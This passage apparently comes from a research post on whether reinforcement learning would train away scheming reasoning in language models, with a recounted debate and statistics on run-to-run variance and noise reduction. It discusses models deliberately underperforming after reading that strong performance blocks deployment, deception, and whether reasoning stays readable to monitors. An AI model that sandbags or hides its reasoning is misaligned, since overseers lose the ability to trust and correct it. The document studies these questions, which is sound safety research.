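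Roger agreed to limit his claim to regular training environments. He replied that the examples came from prompts that pointed toward scheming-related behaviour, whereas schemers are mainly predicted to scheme without such prompts. The commenter answered that some tests gave the model no role or goal. In one, the model only found documentation saying that developers would not deploy it if it performed too well. Roger said this kind of evidence was among the biggest updates in favour of scheming, but still not a very large one, because he expects deception to become less common when the deceptive option is less obvious.

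They also disagreed about whether people can still read the reasoning. The commenter said RL was making it less legible and offered to bet that an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could not understand it. Roger expected the older model to succeed in clear cases, such as deliberate sabotage of research. Another commenter doubted that reasoning learned from human text has to work the way human reasoning does, even if the words look human. Roger replied that he meant only the written reasoning, not the computation that produces each token.

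The first objection could affect the prediction in a way neither of them discusses. If guessing how developers will score an answer helps a model earn reward, RL might keep a passage of strategic reasoning even with plenty of exploration and a strong length penalty. Roger doubts that such guessing helps much, because current models don't know how developers will grade them. An experimenter could test whether the passage raises reward by deleting it from some answers, letting the model continue, and comparing the rewards.

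### How much reinforcement-learning runs differ

As in pre-training, a difference must be larger for an observer to detect it by comparing finished models than for gradient descent to resolve it. Khatri and colleagues ran one recipe three times and fitted a curve to each run to predict its final success rate. The predictions varied by up to 1.5 points in either direction, so the team treats differences below 2 points as uncertain. That margin is about 23 times R1-Zero's limit.

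Smaller studies find standard deviations of around half a point. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) ran GRPO with three seeds and averaged accuracy over six mathematical benchmarks. The standard deviation was 0.46 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.44 for a 7-billion-parameter one. We calculate 0.57 points on a mathematics competition from the results for three seeds in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), and 0.34 points on visual Sudoku puzzles from those in *AdaC-GRPO* (2026). With a standard deviation of 0.45 points, detecting a difference of 0.087 points with 80% power would take about 420 runs of each kind.

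Pairing runs by seed seems to help more than it did in the pre-training studies. *The Illusion of Diversity* compared GRPO with a variant called VEPO on the same three seeds. For the smaller model, VEPO's gains were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, and their variance was about 19 times smaller than it would be for unpaired runs. For the larger model, the variance was about five times smaller. Three seeds are too few to measure these reductions precisely. One likely reason pairing helps more is that all the runs start from the same pretrained model, so they resemble late forks of a single run.

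Behaviour can vary much more than accuracy. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models to act or abstain, using a reward for either accuracy or faithful reasoning, and measured how strongly their stated reasoning affected their actions. With the accuracy reward, the effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for the three seeds, so even its sign changed. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the two rewards. If scheming varies this much, a single run of Roger's experiment would be weak evidence about whether the prediction is right, and several seeds would be needed.

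### Reducing the noise

The simplest way to reduce gradient noise is to use more answers per update. When Khatri and colleagues raised the batch from 768 to 2,048, the fitted final success rate rose from 61% to 64.5%, an increase larger than their margin of error. Changing the number of answers per question from 8 to 32, with the total fixed, made little difference. Their filter for groups with uniform rewards also improved the final success rate. It stops those groups from counting toward the batch size, though it adds no information because they already had zero advantage.

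*Cost-Aware Learning* (Mohri, Globerson and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to choose which answers to compute gradients for. The size of an answer's advantage predicts the size of its gradient very well, so the method picks answers with probability proportional to |A_i|/√c_i, where A_i is the advantage and c_i is the combined length of the question and answer. It then reweights the chosen answers to keep the average gradient the same, so long answers are used less often but aren't penalized on average. An 8-billion-parameter model matched GRPO's best accuracy with 51% fewer tokens in the gradient computation, though this doesn't count the tokens needed to generate the answers. The method would therefore save computation without adding a speed penalty for schemers.

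None of these methods can compare the model's answers with ones it never samples. For that, developers would have to change the answers themselves, for example by giving half of each group a different opening. In a run of R1-Zero's size, this would lower the smallest resolvable difference from 1.4 points to 0.087 for a passage that otherwise appears in 99.9% of answers. The mild penalty on the 30-token passage would still be too small to resolve unless the developers also divided by the group's standard deviation and kept the groups in which every answer was right.
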